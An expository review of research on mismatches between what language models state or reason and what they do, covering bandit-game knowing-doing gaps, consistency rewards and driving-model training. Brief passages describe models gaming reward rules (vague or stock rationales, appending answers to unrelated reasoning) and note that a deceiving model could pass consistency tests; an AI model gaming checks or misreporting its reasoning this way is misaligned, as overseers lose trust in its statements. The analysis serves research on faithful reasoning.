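# Training methods that bring language models' statements and actions into agreement

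## What it means for a model's statements and actions to agree

A language model is a program that produces text, which people now use to take actions as well as to answer questions. For example, a model's output can move a piece in a game, run a command on a computer or order a test for a patient. The same model can therefore make a statement about a situation and also act in it, and the statement and the action are not always consistent.

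*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between statements and actions in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text characters. The failures the researchers examined included three moves into a wall. When they asked the model about the same maze, it correctly answered in all three cases that there was a wall in the direction it had chosen. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. Okcu and colleagues also caution that they asked the questions in a separate run, so the model's answers may rest on information it did not use when choosing the move. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark made of computer games, had already reported a similar pattern in the dungeon game NetHack. In a separate conversation, models of the time correctly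 answered that leaving the first level means instant death and that rotten food can kill, but in play they often left the dungeon early and often died of rotten food.

Such mismatches matter to users because they must rely mostly on the model's statements. If a medical model puts the chance of heart disease at 10 per cent but acts as though it were 60, a doctor who checks the stated number is not checking the estimate the model acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason that mismatches also matter to developers. A medical model that asks too few follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and these faults need different repairs. Developers can use the model's stated probability to distinguish them only if that probability bears on what the model does.

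Whether models have beliefs also matters for detecting deception. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so testing for deception presupposes that the deceiver has beliefs to compare with its words.

### A minimal notion of belief

Here, "belief" means only a state that responds to evidence about how things are and guides both what the believer says and what it does. A belief can meet this definition and still be badly wrong.

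Yamin and colleagues define agreement by two testable properties. Let θ be the fact in question (say, whether a patient has a disease), p the probability of θ that the model reports, and a the action it chooses in a separate conversation from the same evidence. Sufficiency means that p captures all the information about θ behind the model's choice, so a carries no further information about θ once p is known (a ⊥ θ | p). Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30 per cent to each patient in a group. If the patients it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the ones it clears, its choices drew on information missing from its reports. Action guidance means that as p rises, the model shifts towards the actions that are worth more when θ is true. Both properties are needed, since a model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test.

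All sixteen combinations of four medical tasks and four model set-ups failed the strict test of sufficiency, though the size of the failures varied a good deal. Knowing the action as well as the report cut the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Results were better for action guidance, with only one clear violation.

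Agreement between what someone says and what they do is a sign of belief because a single belief can explain both. Suppose a walker says that the ice on a pond is thin and then goes round it. The hypothesis that she thinks the ice is thin accounts for her remark and her route. If she says it and then walks straight across, an observer needs another explanation, such as that she was joking, was distracted or wanted to get in the water. The more of her behaviour the single hypothesis predicts, the less likely it is that the match is due to luck.

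Smolin and Wilder apply this reasoning to models. They took 500 cases from each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments) and asked for sixteen outputs on each case, some of them probability judgements and some decisions. From one group of outputs they inferred a number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the predictions were much worse for weaker models.

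Agreement of this kind is evidence of a belief but doesn't prove it. Yamin and colleagues say that a pass on their tests is closer to a failure to refute the reported belief than to a demonstration of it, and they concede that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would pass. Theories of belief also differ on whether there is more to believing something than predictive success. And the inference from the walker's behaviour assumes that nobody arranged for her route to match her remarks. If someone pays her whenever they match, the match is weaker evidence of what she thinks about the ice.

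A mismatch between a model's statements and actions is not conclusive either. Okcu and colleagues separate three sources of a bad move: a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure to choose correctly given accurate beliefs and sound preferences. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance and declines a favourable bet on it may be averse to betting. Smolin and Wilder found something similar in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet than when it stated an equivalent threshold. The models' choices still tracked the same inferred probability, but the point at which they acted changed.

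### Four gaps that go by similar names

**Rationale against action.** A rationale is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, also called its chain of thought. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average payouts. They told it to score each button by adding a bonus for rarely tried buttons to the average payout so far, and then to press the button with the top score. Over 64 games of 50 presses, the model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its rationales. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). In this report, the knowing-doing gap is the share of cases in which the model identifies the right action in its rationale but takes another.

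Other writers use the term more loosely. *BALROG* applies it to knowledge that a model shows in a different conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, applies it to a model that writes out a correct algorithm but makes mistakes in running it, a problem that disappears when a separate program runs the algorithm. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a "knowledge-action gap" that involves no statement. A simple classifier reading the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly, scoring 98.2 per cent on a standard ranking measure, while the model's written output flagged 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 53 points. The contrast is real, but the size of the gap means little because the two figures measure different things.

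**Generator-validator consistency** is how often a model's judgement of its own answer fits the kind of answer it was asked to give. The model first generates an answer, then acts as validator when a fresh prompt presents that answer and asks whether it is right. A model is inconsistent if, when asked for the capital of Australia, it answers Sydney and then judges that answer false. But if the first prompt asked for a wrong answer, a verdict of "wrong" counts as agreement.

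**Self-description against behaviour.** A self-description is a model's statement about its own conduct, reasons or tendencies. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models rate whether they should encourage each of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, in a person seeking advice, and then write the advice. They scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.3. The four models tested scored between 0.44 and 0.48, and making a model reason step by step first lowered the score in three of them. These scores probably overstate the conflict, because a value that the advice never mentions is treated as a neutral stance. A model that endorses security and then gives sensible advice based on something else is therefore counted as inconsistent. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports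 a similar mismatch in the Trust Game, an experiment in which one player must decide whether to trust another with money. It compares what models playing human characters state about behaviour in the game with how those characters behave when the models play it.

A model can contradict itself across related questions, for instance by changing its answer when a question is paraphrased or its options are reordered. Its probabilities can also contradict each other. A patient's overall risk must equal the average of the risks in each subgroup the patient might belong to, weighted by how likely each subgroup is. A model therefore contradicts itself if it reports a risk of 10 per cent for a patient under fifty, 20 per cent for an older patient, and 30 per cent when the age is left out, because no weighted average of 10 and 20 is 30. Yamin and colleagues also tested for this kind of consistency,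 and the models that did well at matching their decisions to their reports did not reliably do well on it.

Only some of these comparisons involve an action in the full sense. Every action by a language model begins as text, but a full action also changes something outside the conversation, and the model has to continue from the result. In the button games, a short program searches the output for the word ACTION and a button's name, then presses that button, and the model's next input records the payout. The maze also meets this standard. Judging an answer or answering a related question does not, because it only compares one piece of text with another. For self-description, it depends on the test. A transfer of money inside a game is an action, though a simulated one, while written advice is further from an action because somebody else has to act on it. *Large Language Models Often Say One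 Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, in which the "deeds" are multiple-choice answers about imagined situations.

### How a model produces text, and how training changes it

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it has produced an answer, a rationale or a move. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. So when a model replies in two separate conversations, only its weights and any text the prompts share can make the replies agree.

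A rationale and the action that follows it are more closely tied, because the rationale is part of the model's input when it acts. Okcu and colleagues showed how strong this tie can be by pairing the maze position from one decision with the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the position. This influence makes the button results more striking, since they show that a model can write down the right button and still press a different one.

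Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example outputs and adjust the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. They maximise the sum of log π(y | x) over the examples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y after prompt x. The model learns to imitate the examples, which may contain statements, actions or both.

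Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning trains a model on its own outputs. The model responds to a prompt, a rule assigns the response a reward r, and training shifts the response's probability in proportion to r − b, where b is a baseline such as the model's usual reward. Responses with rewards above the baseline become more probable, and those with rewards below it become less probable. In Schmied and colleagues' version, the reward is the button's payout, with a five-point penalty if the output names no valid button. The rationale and button press form a single output with a single reward, which does not depend on whether the press follows from the rationale.

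Preference optimisation trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. Because only relative probability counts, both outputs can become less probable, provided the preferred one's probability falls proportionally less.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. They keep a frozen copy, π_ref, and maximise the average reward minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the new model, π, have moved from those of the copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps prevent training from damaging the model's general abilities. It can also affect whether training changes what the model says or what it does. If a training goal rewards agreement alone, and slightly rewording a statement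 would achieve it but changing the action would require a large shift in probabilities, the penalty favours the rewording.

### Three ways a gap can close

If a model reports a wall to its right but moves right anyway, training could bring its statement and action into agreement in three ways. It could change the action, so that the model still reports the wall but goes round it. It could change the statement, so that the model still walks into the wall but reports an open path. Or it could change both, so that the model reports an open path upwards and moves up, which is an improvement if that path is open and a new error if it is not. All of these outcomes would receive a perfect score if the score counted only matches between statement and action. To tell them apart, an experimenter also has to record how often the statement is right and how often the action is right.

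Whether one model has a smaller gap between its statements and actions than another can depend on how the gap is measured. *PaperGuide* (2026) compares PaperGuide-7B, a small model for reading research papers, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a three-button version of the payout game. PaperGuide-7B gave a correct rationale in 16.5 per cent of steps, against 13.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and acted on its correct rationales 50.3 per cent of the time, against 41.6 per cent. *PaperGuide* describes this as a narrower knowing-doing gap, which is accurate for steps with a correct rationale. Across all steps, however, PaperGuide-7B identified the right button and pressed another 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gap is no narrower by this measure because PaperGuide-7B gave correct rationales more often and so had more chances to act against them.

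## Reinforcement learning on task reward

A developer who wants a model to act on its own reasoning can reward it for acting well and hope that its actions come to match its reasoning. Schmied and colleagues tried this with the button games in which Gemma2 27B often worked out the right button but pressed another. Two studies from 2024 had already reported this knowing-doing gap. *BALROG* described it in computer games. Ruoss and colleagues found that leading models of the time barely beat a Tic-tac-toe opponent that moves at random, and they suggested the gap as a broad explanation for such failures. The games in these studies were complex, which made it hard to count how often a model knew the right move but made another. In the button games, a short program can compute the right move at every step.

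### The game and its reward

The button game is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. Here the arms are five, ten or twenty coloured buttons, and each press gives the button's fixed average reward plus random noise. A game lasts 50 presses. To maximize its total reward, the player has to use some presses on buttons it knows little about and the rest on buttons that seem to give high rewards.

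The prompt tells the model that it is a bandit algorithm in a room with buttons, explains the rewards, and asks it to think briefly, step by step. It ends with a record of every press so far and the reward each one gave. The model must finish its output with "ACTION=" and the name of a button. During training, it has 256 tokens for the rationale and the action together. If the output names no valid button, the program running the task picks one at random.

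The reward for each output is the payout of the button it names. If the output names no valid button, the reward is the random button's payout minus 5 points. The researchers rescale the payouts so that the penalty doesn't influence training too much. With this penalty, the models named a valid button every time from early in training.

A press can matter for the rest of the game, because it may reveal a button worth pressing again. Training therefore credits each output with all the rewards from that press to the end of the game, minus a baseline for what the model usually earns. The difference is called the advantage, A. The training goal is to maximise the average of

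min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where ρ is the probability that the current model gives to the whole output, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it produced it. If A is positive, raising ρ makes the output more likely and increases the score, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. If A is negative, lowering ρ helps until it reaches 1 − ε. Schmied and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so no single batch of games can pull the model very far. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the original model, with β set to 0.05.

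This reward does not compare the rationale with the action. Suppose the rationale concludes that yellow is the best button, the model presses red, and the rest of the game goes better than usual. Training then makes the model more likely to argue for yellow and then press red. Task reward favours agreement only where following the rationale leads to higher reward than departing from it, so any agreement it produces is a by-product. Other methods reward agreement directly, whether or not it improves task reward.

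Following a sound rationale doesn't always increase reward within 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues compared the models with the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, a standard bandit method that tries every button once before repeating any. In games with twenty buttons, untrained Gemma2 9B and 27B did better than this algorithm, which used 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once. The researchers rightly call the result an artefact of the short games. But training uses the same short games, so a model that faithfully carried out the algorithm in its rationale could get less reward than one that ignored it.

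### How the gap was scored

To measure the gap, the researchers gave Gemma2 27B a different prompt and up to 2,048 tokens per press. The prompt told it to write out the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, compute a value for every button and act on those values. The algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far:

value = average payout + √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the number of presses so far in the game, and N is the number of presses of that button. The bonus is large for a button with few presses because its average is still uncertain. If a button is untried, N is zero and the algorithm treats its value as infinite.

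An example prompt in the paper records five presses in a five-button game: green paid 0.3, blue 0.1, orange −0.5, red 0.5, and green again 0.24. Nobody has pressed yellow. With t = 5, the values are:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
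| Yellow | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

In the paper's terms, the optimal action is the button with the highest value (yellow), and the greedy action is the button with the highest value among those already tried (red). Any other press counts as "other". A press that is both greedy and optimal counts as optimal. Once the player has tried every button, the greedy and optimal buttons are the same, so a press can count as greedy only while some button remains untried.

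To score "knowing", a program read the values the model wrote between special tags and checked whether the highest belonged to the right button. The values didn't have to be correct, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. The researchers used the 27B model for this test because the 2B and 9B models had trouble computing the values and putting them inside the tags.

Over 64 games of 50 presses, Schmied and colleagues report the following results, in per cent:

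| | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong rationale | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The table's six cells add up to 100, allowing for rounding, so they are shares of all presses. The paper's text wrongly gives 58 per cent greedy and 21 per cent optimal as shares of the cases with a correct rationale. Those shares are 58.1/90.3, or 64 per cent, and 21.6/90.3, or 24 per cent, so the 64 per cent in the paper's introduction is right. The paper also gives the proportion of correct rationales as 87 per cent in the main text and 89 per cent in an appendix, and neither matches the 90.3 per cent in the table. These discrepancies are small and don't affect the main finding, which is that in 68.7 per cent of all presses the model computed values that favoured the correct button but pressed a different one.

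The finding doesn't seem to be due to an unclear prompt. Telling the model in strong terms to prefer untried buttons, and explaining that an infinite value beats any finite one, gave similar results.

Still, the figures make the gap look broader than it is. A press can count as greedy only while some button is untried, so at least 65 per cent of the presses came at such a point. The model could then identify the top button just by remembering that untried buttons have infinite value. The 90 per cent score for knowing therefore mostly shows that the model remembered this rule, and is much weaker evidence that it could weigh the results from buttons it had tried.

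The score for doing also counts one omission many times. Suppose a model playing a five-button game of 50 presses tries four buttons in its first four presses and never tries the fifth. Even if it then always presses the highest-valued of the four, the remaining 46 presses all count as greedy, and its optimal share is 8 per cent. If it had pressed the fifth button once, at the fifth step, and otherwise followed the same rule, every press would have counted as optimal. A large gap on this measure can therefore come from a reluctance to try new buttons, even if the model otherwise acts on what it has worked out.

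In the paper's own example of the gap, the model contradicted itself within its rationale, before it acted. It had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculated values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green (the correct figures are about 1.58 and 1.62) and gave the untried buttons an infinite value, noting that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The program counted the rationale as correct because the computed values put the untried buttons first, but the press followed the rationale's false conclusion. It is unclear from the scores how many of the other mismatches were like this. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because training a model to obey the last line of its rationale would not fix this one.

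### What training changed

The researchers trained Gemma2 2B and 9B but did not successfully fine-tune the 27B model. They tried LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights, on the 9B and 27B models, but it didn't improve the models' decisions enough. For the main experiments, they made 30,000 updates to the model using a pool of 512 games, then tested it on games outside the pool.

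Their main measure of performance was regret, which is the average payout of the best button minus that of the button the model chose, summed over every press in a game. Training clearly reduced regret for the 2B model, with five, ten and twenty buttons and at all three levels of noise. The result for the 9B model is less clear. Schmied and colleagues write in the main text that training lowered its regret too, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the untrained 9B model beat the trained one in the main comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that a game of 50 presses was too short for it to benefit. That is possible, but they did not test this explanation, since they ran longer games only with untrained models.

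Training also made the 2B model try more buttons. Before training, it tried 40 per cent of the buttons in a ten-button game, while the 9B and 27B models tried 65 per cent. All three mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses, and doubling the length of the game made no difference for the 2B and 27B models. Training raised the 2B model's coverage by 12 per cent, which probably means percentage points, since the paper elsewhere says the trained model tried about half of the buttons. Coverage was below its starting level after the first 10,000 updates and rose above it later.

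Third, training partly reduced the 2B model's habit of repeating itself. The researchers wrote artificial game records in which one button appeared up to 100 extra times in a row, then checked which button the model favoured next. Before training, the model mostly favoured the button it had seen most often, even when another had earned a higher reward. With up to ten repetitions, training cut the share of such choices from 70 to 35 per cent. Most of the difference was a shift to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, which rose from 8 to 35 per cent of choices. Some of these choices may have been useful exploration, but the category also includes bad ones. With many repetitions, the trained model still favoured the most frequent button.

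**Rewarding exploration.** The researchers then added 1 point to the reward each time the model pressed a button it had not yet tried in that game. Coverage rose from about 50 to 70 per cent, and regret fell below the level that ordinary training had reached. This bonus is the most direct fix for the fault behind most of the measured gap, but it rewards the action regardless of the rationale. A model could earn it by pressing a new button after writing a rationale for pressing a familiar one.

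Another intervention forced the model to try every button once at the start of the game. This greatly reduced regret, even in untrained models. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the models choose well once they have enough information but gather it poorly. After the forced tries, the greedy and optimal buttons are the same by definition, so no press can count as greedy, and the biggest part of the gap disappears without any change to the model. Other methods, such as choosing a random button 10 per cent of the time, asking the model to correct its first answer, and combining 16 separate answers, had mixed effects.

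**Tic-tac-toe.** Each move in Tic-tac-toe changes the board, whereas a press in the button game changes only what the player knows. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training raised the 2B model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random. Against a strong search program, the score rose from −0.95, which means losing almost every game, to 0. The model needed a list of legal moves in its prompt to play this well. Without the list, the trained model averaged 0.45 instead of 0.75 against the random opponent. This is good evidence that task reward improves play in a game with changing positions. But the researchers did not score the model's rationales in these games, so the results don't show whether it had known the better moves before training.

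**Training without a rationale.** To test whether the rationale helped, the researchers trained the 2B model to name a button without reasoning first. This model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the token limit from 256 to 512, which left more room to reason, brought the trained 2B model to about the level of the trained 9B model. With a limit of 64 tokens or fewer, the model learned to avoid the penalty by writing rationales short enough to leave space for a valid action, but these rationales did not help it choose.

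So the rationale affects how well the model plays, which any claim about agreement requires. But this doesn't show that the model does what the rationale recommends. Writing out the payouts might help the model choose a better button even if its choice often differs from the conclusion it stated.

**Imitating an expert.** The last comparison replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers recorded 32,000 games played by the upper-confidence-bound algorithm and made two sets of training examples from them. One set contained only the algorithm's button presses. The other added a written calculation before each press, ending with which button to choose and why. Models trained on either set had about as little regret as the algorithm itself, and less than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

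In the second set, the rationale and the action agreed in every example because the researchers had written each rationale to explain the press. Training on these examples directly teaches a model to make the two agree. A model trained on the first set gave no rationale but played equally well. At least in a game this simple, good play is not evidence that a model's statements guide its actions.

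### Did the gap narrow?

In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Schmied and colleagues still claim that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they did not measure the gap after training. They scored knowing and doing only in the 27B model, which they did not train. The models they trained were the 2B and the 9B. They base the claim on the trained models' lower regret, wider coverage and weaker tendency to repeat actions.

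A much narrower gap is a plausible guess, since most of the gap in the 27B model came from avoiding untried buttons, and the trained 2B model avoided them less. But the change in coverage may be too small to matter much on the original measure. Suppose a model always computes the values correctly and tries four of the buttons in a ten-button game of 50 presses. Some button is still untried at every step, so only the four presses that tried a new button count as optimal, or 8 per cent. If training leads the model to try five buttons, the figure becomes 10 per cent. The score would be much higher in games where the model tried every button, and the average coverage could hide some of these. Even so, a rise in average coverage from 40 to about 50 per cent is weak evidence of a much narrower gap.

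Lower regret is even weaker evidence that the knowing-doing gap has narrowed. *When Greedy Wins*, also presented at ICLR 2026, compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on bandit games, using three kinds of reward. Both methods could reduce regret to about the level of standard bandit algorithms, and the models maintained their performance in games six times longer than those in training. However, an analysis of their play showed that the gains came largely from exploiting known buttons in a more sophisticated but greedier way. If such a model also computed that an untried button had the highest value, its regret could fall while its knowing-doing gap grew.

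Even a real increase in exploration would not show that the model had become better at following its own reasoning. The trained model might reason as before and start to act on that reasoning, as the claim of a narrowed gap suggests. Or it might now recommend exploring in its rationales, where it used to recommend the familiar button. Its presses would then change because its recommendations had changed, and it may be no better at following them than before. Distinguishing these possibilities would require scoring both the rationales and the presses, before and after training. That is difficult because the 2B and 9B models have trouble with the calculation, though an easier version of the task might work.

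The results also come from older small and medium-sized models. Schmied and colleagues found the same reluctance to explore in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, including a 70B model, so it isn't specific to Gemma. They expect their findings to hold for larger models and call for research on the most capable ones. But they measured the gap itself in only one model, and its size there is a poor guide to how current systems behave.

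### PaperGuide's before-and-after comparison

*PaperGuide* comes closer to the missing test, since it applies the knowing-doing measure to a model trained with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions about scientific papers by searching them with software tools. Small models often get stuck in this task and may repeat the same search even after recognising that the answer is probably in another section. To prevent this, PaperGuide has the model write a short plan, called a draft, before searching.

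In the first of two training stages, the small model learned to imitate examples of successful work produced by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A language model had summarised each sequence of actions as a plan, which was then placed before the actions in the training example. The plans matched the actions because they were descriptions of them. The small model thus learned to produce matching plans and actions before any reinforcement learning.

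The second stage used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the plan and the work that followed. Both required a correct final answer, but the size of the plan's reward also depended on the probability the model assigned to the plan's wording. In the button-game training, by contrast, one advantage applied to the entire output. The separate rewards still did not depend on whether the model followed its plan, so a plan with high probability could receive full credit even if the model ignored it and found the answer another way.

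On the paper-reading task, the main benefit was efficiency. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the complete method reduced the number of steps by 31.3 per cent and made the model more likely to finish within the limit, while accuracy rose only slightly. *PaperGuide* interprets this as a narrower knowing-doing gap. The shorter searches suggest that the model spent less time in useless loops, but they don't show that it knew what to do during the longer ones. Task reward did not reliably help. After a standard form of reinforcement learning without drafts, the 7B model's score fell from 23.9 to 21.2 per cent on one of the two sets of questions and rose by half a point on the other.

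The three-button test provides more direct evidence. In it, the trained model acted on its correct rationales more often than the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. Neither training stage used button games, so if the difference is real, what the model learned from reading papers carried over to an unfamiliar task.

However, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because the earlier imitation stage, with its perfectly matched plans and actions, could have produced the whole difference. The researchers did not run the button test on a model that had completed only that stage.

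Each model gave a correct rationale in fewer than a fifth of its steps, although naming one of the three buttons at random would be right about a third of the time. Many of the rationales must have contained no usable answer or been wrong in some systematic way. The percentages for acting on correct rationales therefore describe a small and possibly unusual set of steps, which differs between the models. Of 3,200 steps, the set includes about 530 for the trained model and 440 for the original. Steps within one game also share a history, so they are not independent trials. A model that ignored its rationale and pressed a button at random would match a correct rationale about 33 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, the trained model's 50.3 per cent is a modest improvement on the original's 41.6, and the trained model still acted against half of its correct rationales.

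## Rewarding the match between reasoning and action

Task reward does not depend on whether an action follows from the rationale, so developers can add a second reward for actions that do. Much of the evidence that such a reward is needed comes from models that answer questions about images and videos, where the action is only a choice of answer.

### What outcome reward leaves behind

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts video and text, on multiple-choice questions about household videos. Each video shows someone partway through a task, and the model must pick what the person does next. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each output's reward with the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt.

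Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from 38.4 to 52.3 per cent on questions similar to those in training. But the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9 per cent of outputs, as judged by GPT-4.1. In one case the reasoning suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but the model answered that the person should hit the ball.

Chen and colleagues conclude that outcome reward often damages consistency. Their figures don't establish this because they don't include the model's consistency rate before training. Part of the mismatch also seems to come from the penalty for drifting from the original model. When they removed that penalty and kept the same outcome reward, consistency rose to 70.0 per cent. They suggest that the penalty mostly constrains the rationale, which is much longer than the answer.

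In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a widening gap. They collected about 719,000 outputs from four models that take images, at early, middle and late stages of training, and used GPT-5 to compare the conclusion of each rationale with the final answer. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the rationale's conclusion, as one would expect if training had improved the answers and neglected the reasoning.

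The gap doesn't always widen. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a model rewarded only for its answers was slightly more consistent than the original model, by about two percentage points.

### How Alpamayo-R1 compares a plan with a trajectory

Rewarding good reasoning does not ensure that a model's actions match it either, as NVIDIA found with its driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short rationale, and then produces a trajectory for roughly the next six seconds. The trajectory has 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends).

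The model first learned by imitation from 700,000 video segments that paired a rationale with the car's recorded path. Other models, such as GPT-5, wrote most of these rationales after seeing where the car went next, so each rationale was meant to match its path. After this training, however, the model's own rationales and paths agreed only 62 per cent of the time. Errors in the scoring rule may explain some of the shortfall.

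To score a match, a program converts the trajectory into labels for speed, such as "gentle decelerate" or "stop", and for steering, such as "steer left" or "go straight". It then searches the rationale for an intended behaviour from a fixed list of driving decisions and uses rules to compare the two. For example, a lane change to the left should appear in the trajectory as a steer to the left, a brief steer to the right and then straight driving. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering fit the rationale, and 0 otherwise. If the rationale says to slow down and keep the lane, a trajectory that keeps the lane at constant speed gets a reward of 0. The reward is also 0 if the program can't match the rationale to a decision on its list.

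Two other rewards apply. A large reasoning model grades the rationale from 0 to 5 against a reference rationale, checking both the planned behaviour and its causes. A trajectory reward penalises distance from the recorded path, collisions and jerky motion. The paper's description of the reward doesn't give the components' relative weights. These matter because this version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without rescaling the result. If the researchers added the rewards without weighting them, one extra point on the rationale's grade would count as much as a complete match.

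NVIDIA tested the combinations on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Consistency | Rationale grade | Average distance from recorded path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for rationale | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for rationale and match | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for rationale, match and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

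Rewarding the rationale alone improved its grade but made the trajectory less likely to follow it. Adding the match reward reversed this drop, raising the consistency score to 0.85, and brought the trajectory closer to the recorded one. The score is probably computed with the same rule as the reward, so its rise may partly show that the model learned to satisfy that rule. The shorter distance from the recorded trajectory is a more independent sign of improvement.

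Close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 per cent, when NVIDIA added the match reward, and fell to 3.7 per cent only with the safety reward.

NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for a model that produced only trajectories. This compares driving with and without rationales, so it doesn't show whether the match reward helped.

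### Three ways to score a match

Alpamayo-R1's fixed rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it checks only whether the car's actions match the rationale. If the rationale is to brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, braking still counts as a match. The separate grade for the rationale has to catch that error. The rule also encourages the model to use stock phrases, since unrecognised wording earns no reward.

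In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone and gave vague rationales a neutral score, halfway between the lowest and highest. If a rationale that contradicts the action scores 0, a vague one 0.5 and a matching one 1, then a model whose specific rationales match its actions less than half the time would score higher by being vague.

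In their main set-up, adding the match reward raised success on steps with misleading screens or instructions from 78.6 to 80.2 per cent, while success on ordinary steps fell from 66.4 to 65.6 per cent. These comparisons measure whether the agent chose the right action, so they don't show whether its actions agreed with its rationales more often. Periodically reminding agents of their plan is a simpler remedy to compare against. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that such reminders made software agents depart from the plan less and perform better.

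A judge model can handle wording that a fixed rule would miss. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-5's labels to estimate the probability that each rationale supported its answer. They rescaled the task and consistency rewards separately before combining them, so that neither would dominate.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reduced mismatches in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test and raised accuracy in 15. The best result was on visual puzzles, where Qwen2-VL-7B's mismatch rate fell from 30.2 to 5.0 per cent and its accuracy rose from 77.0 to 82.0 per cent. On one mathematics test, the smallest model's mismatch rate rose from 47.0 to 54.8 per cent and its accuracy fell from 15.4 to 11.7 per cent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write rationales too empty for a consistency reward to help.

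The judge's instructions required GPT-5 to extract the rationale's final conclusion and compare it with the answer, so a rationale could argue for one answer, switch in its last line, and still count as consistent. The button-game rationale that favoured the untried buttons but then named green would pass, because the model did press green. A classifier trained on these labels may reward a model for adding its answer to the end of its reasoning without changing the rest.

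A single label also doesn't show which type of mismatch occurred, and each type may need a different fix. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures agents' behaviour without using the results for training. Its judge separates four failures: calling a different tool from the one announced, calling the announced tool with different settings, omitting an announced call, and making an unannounced one.

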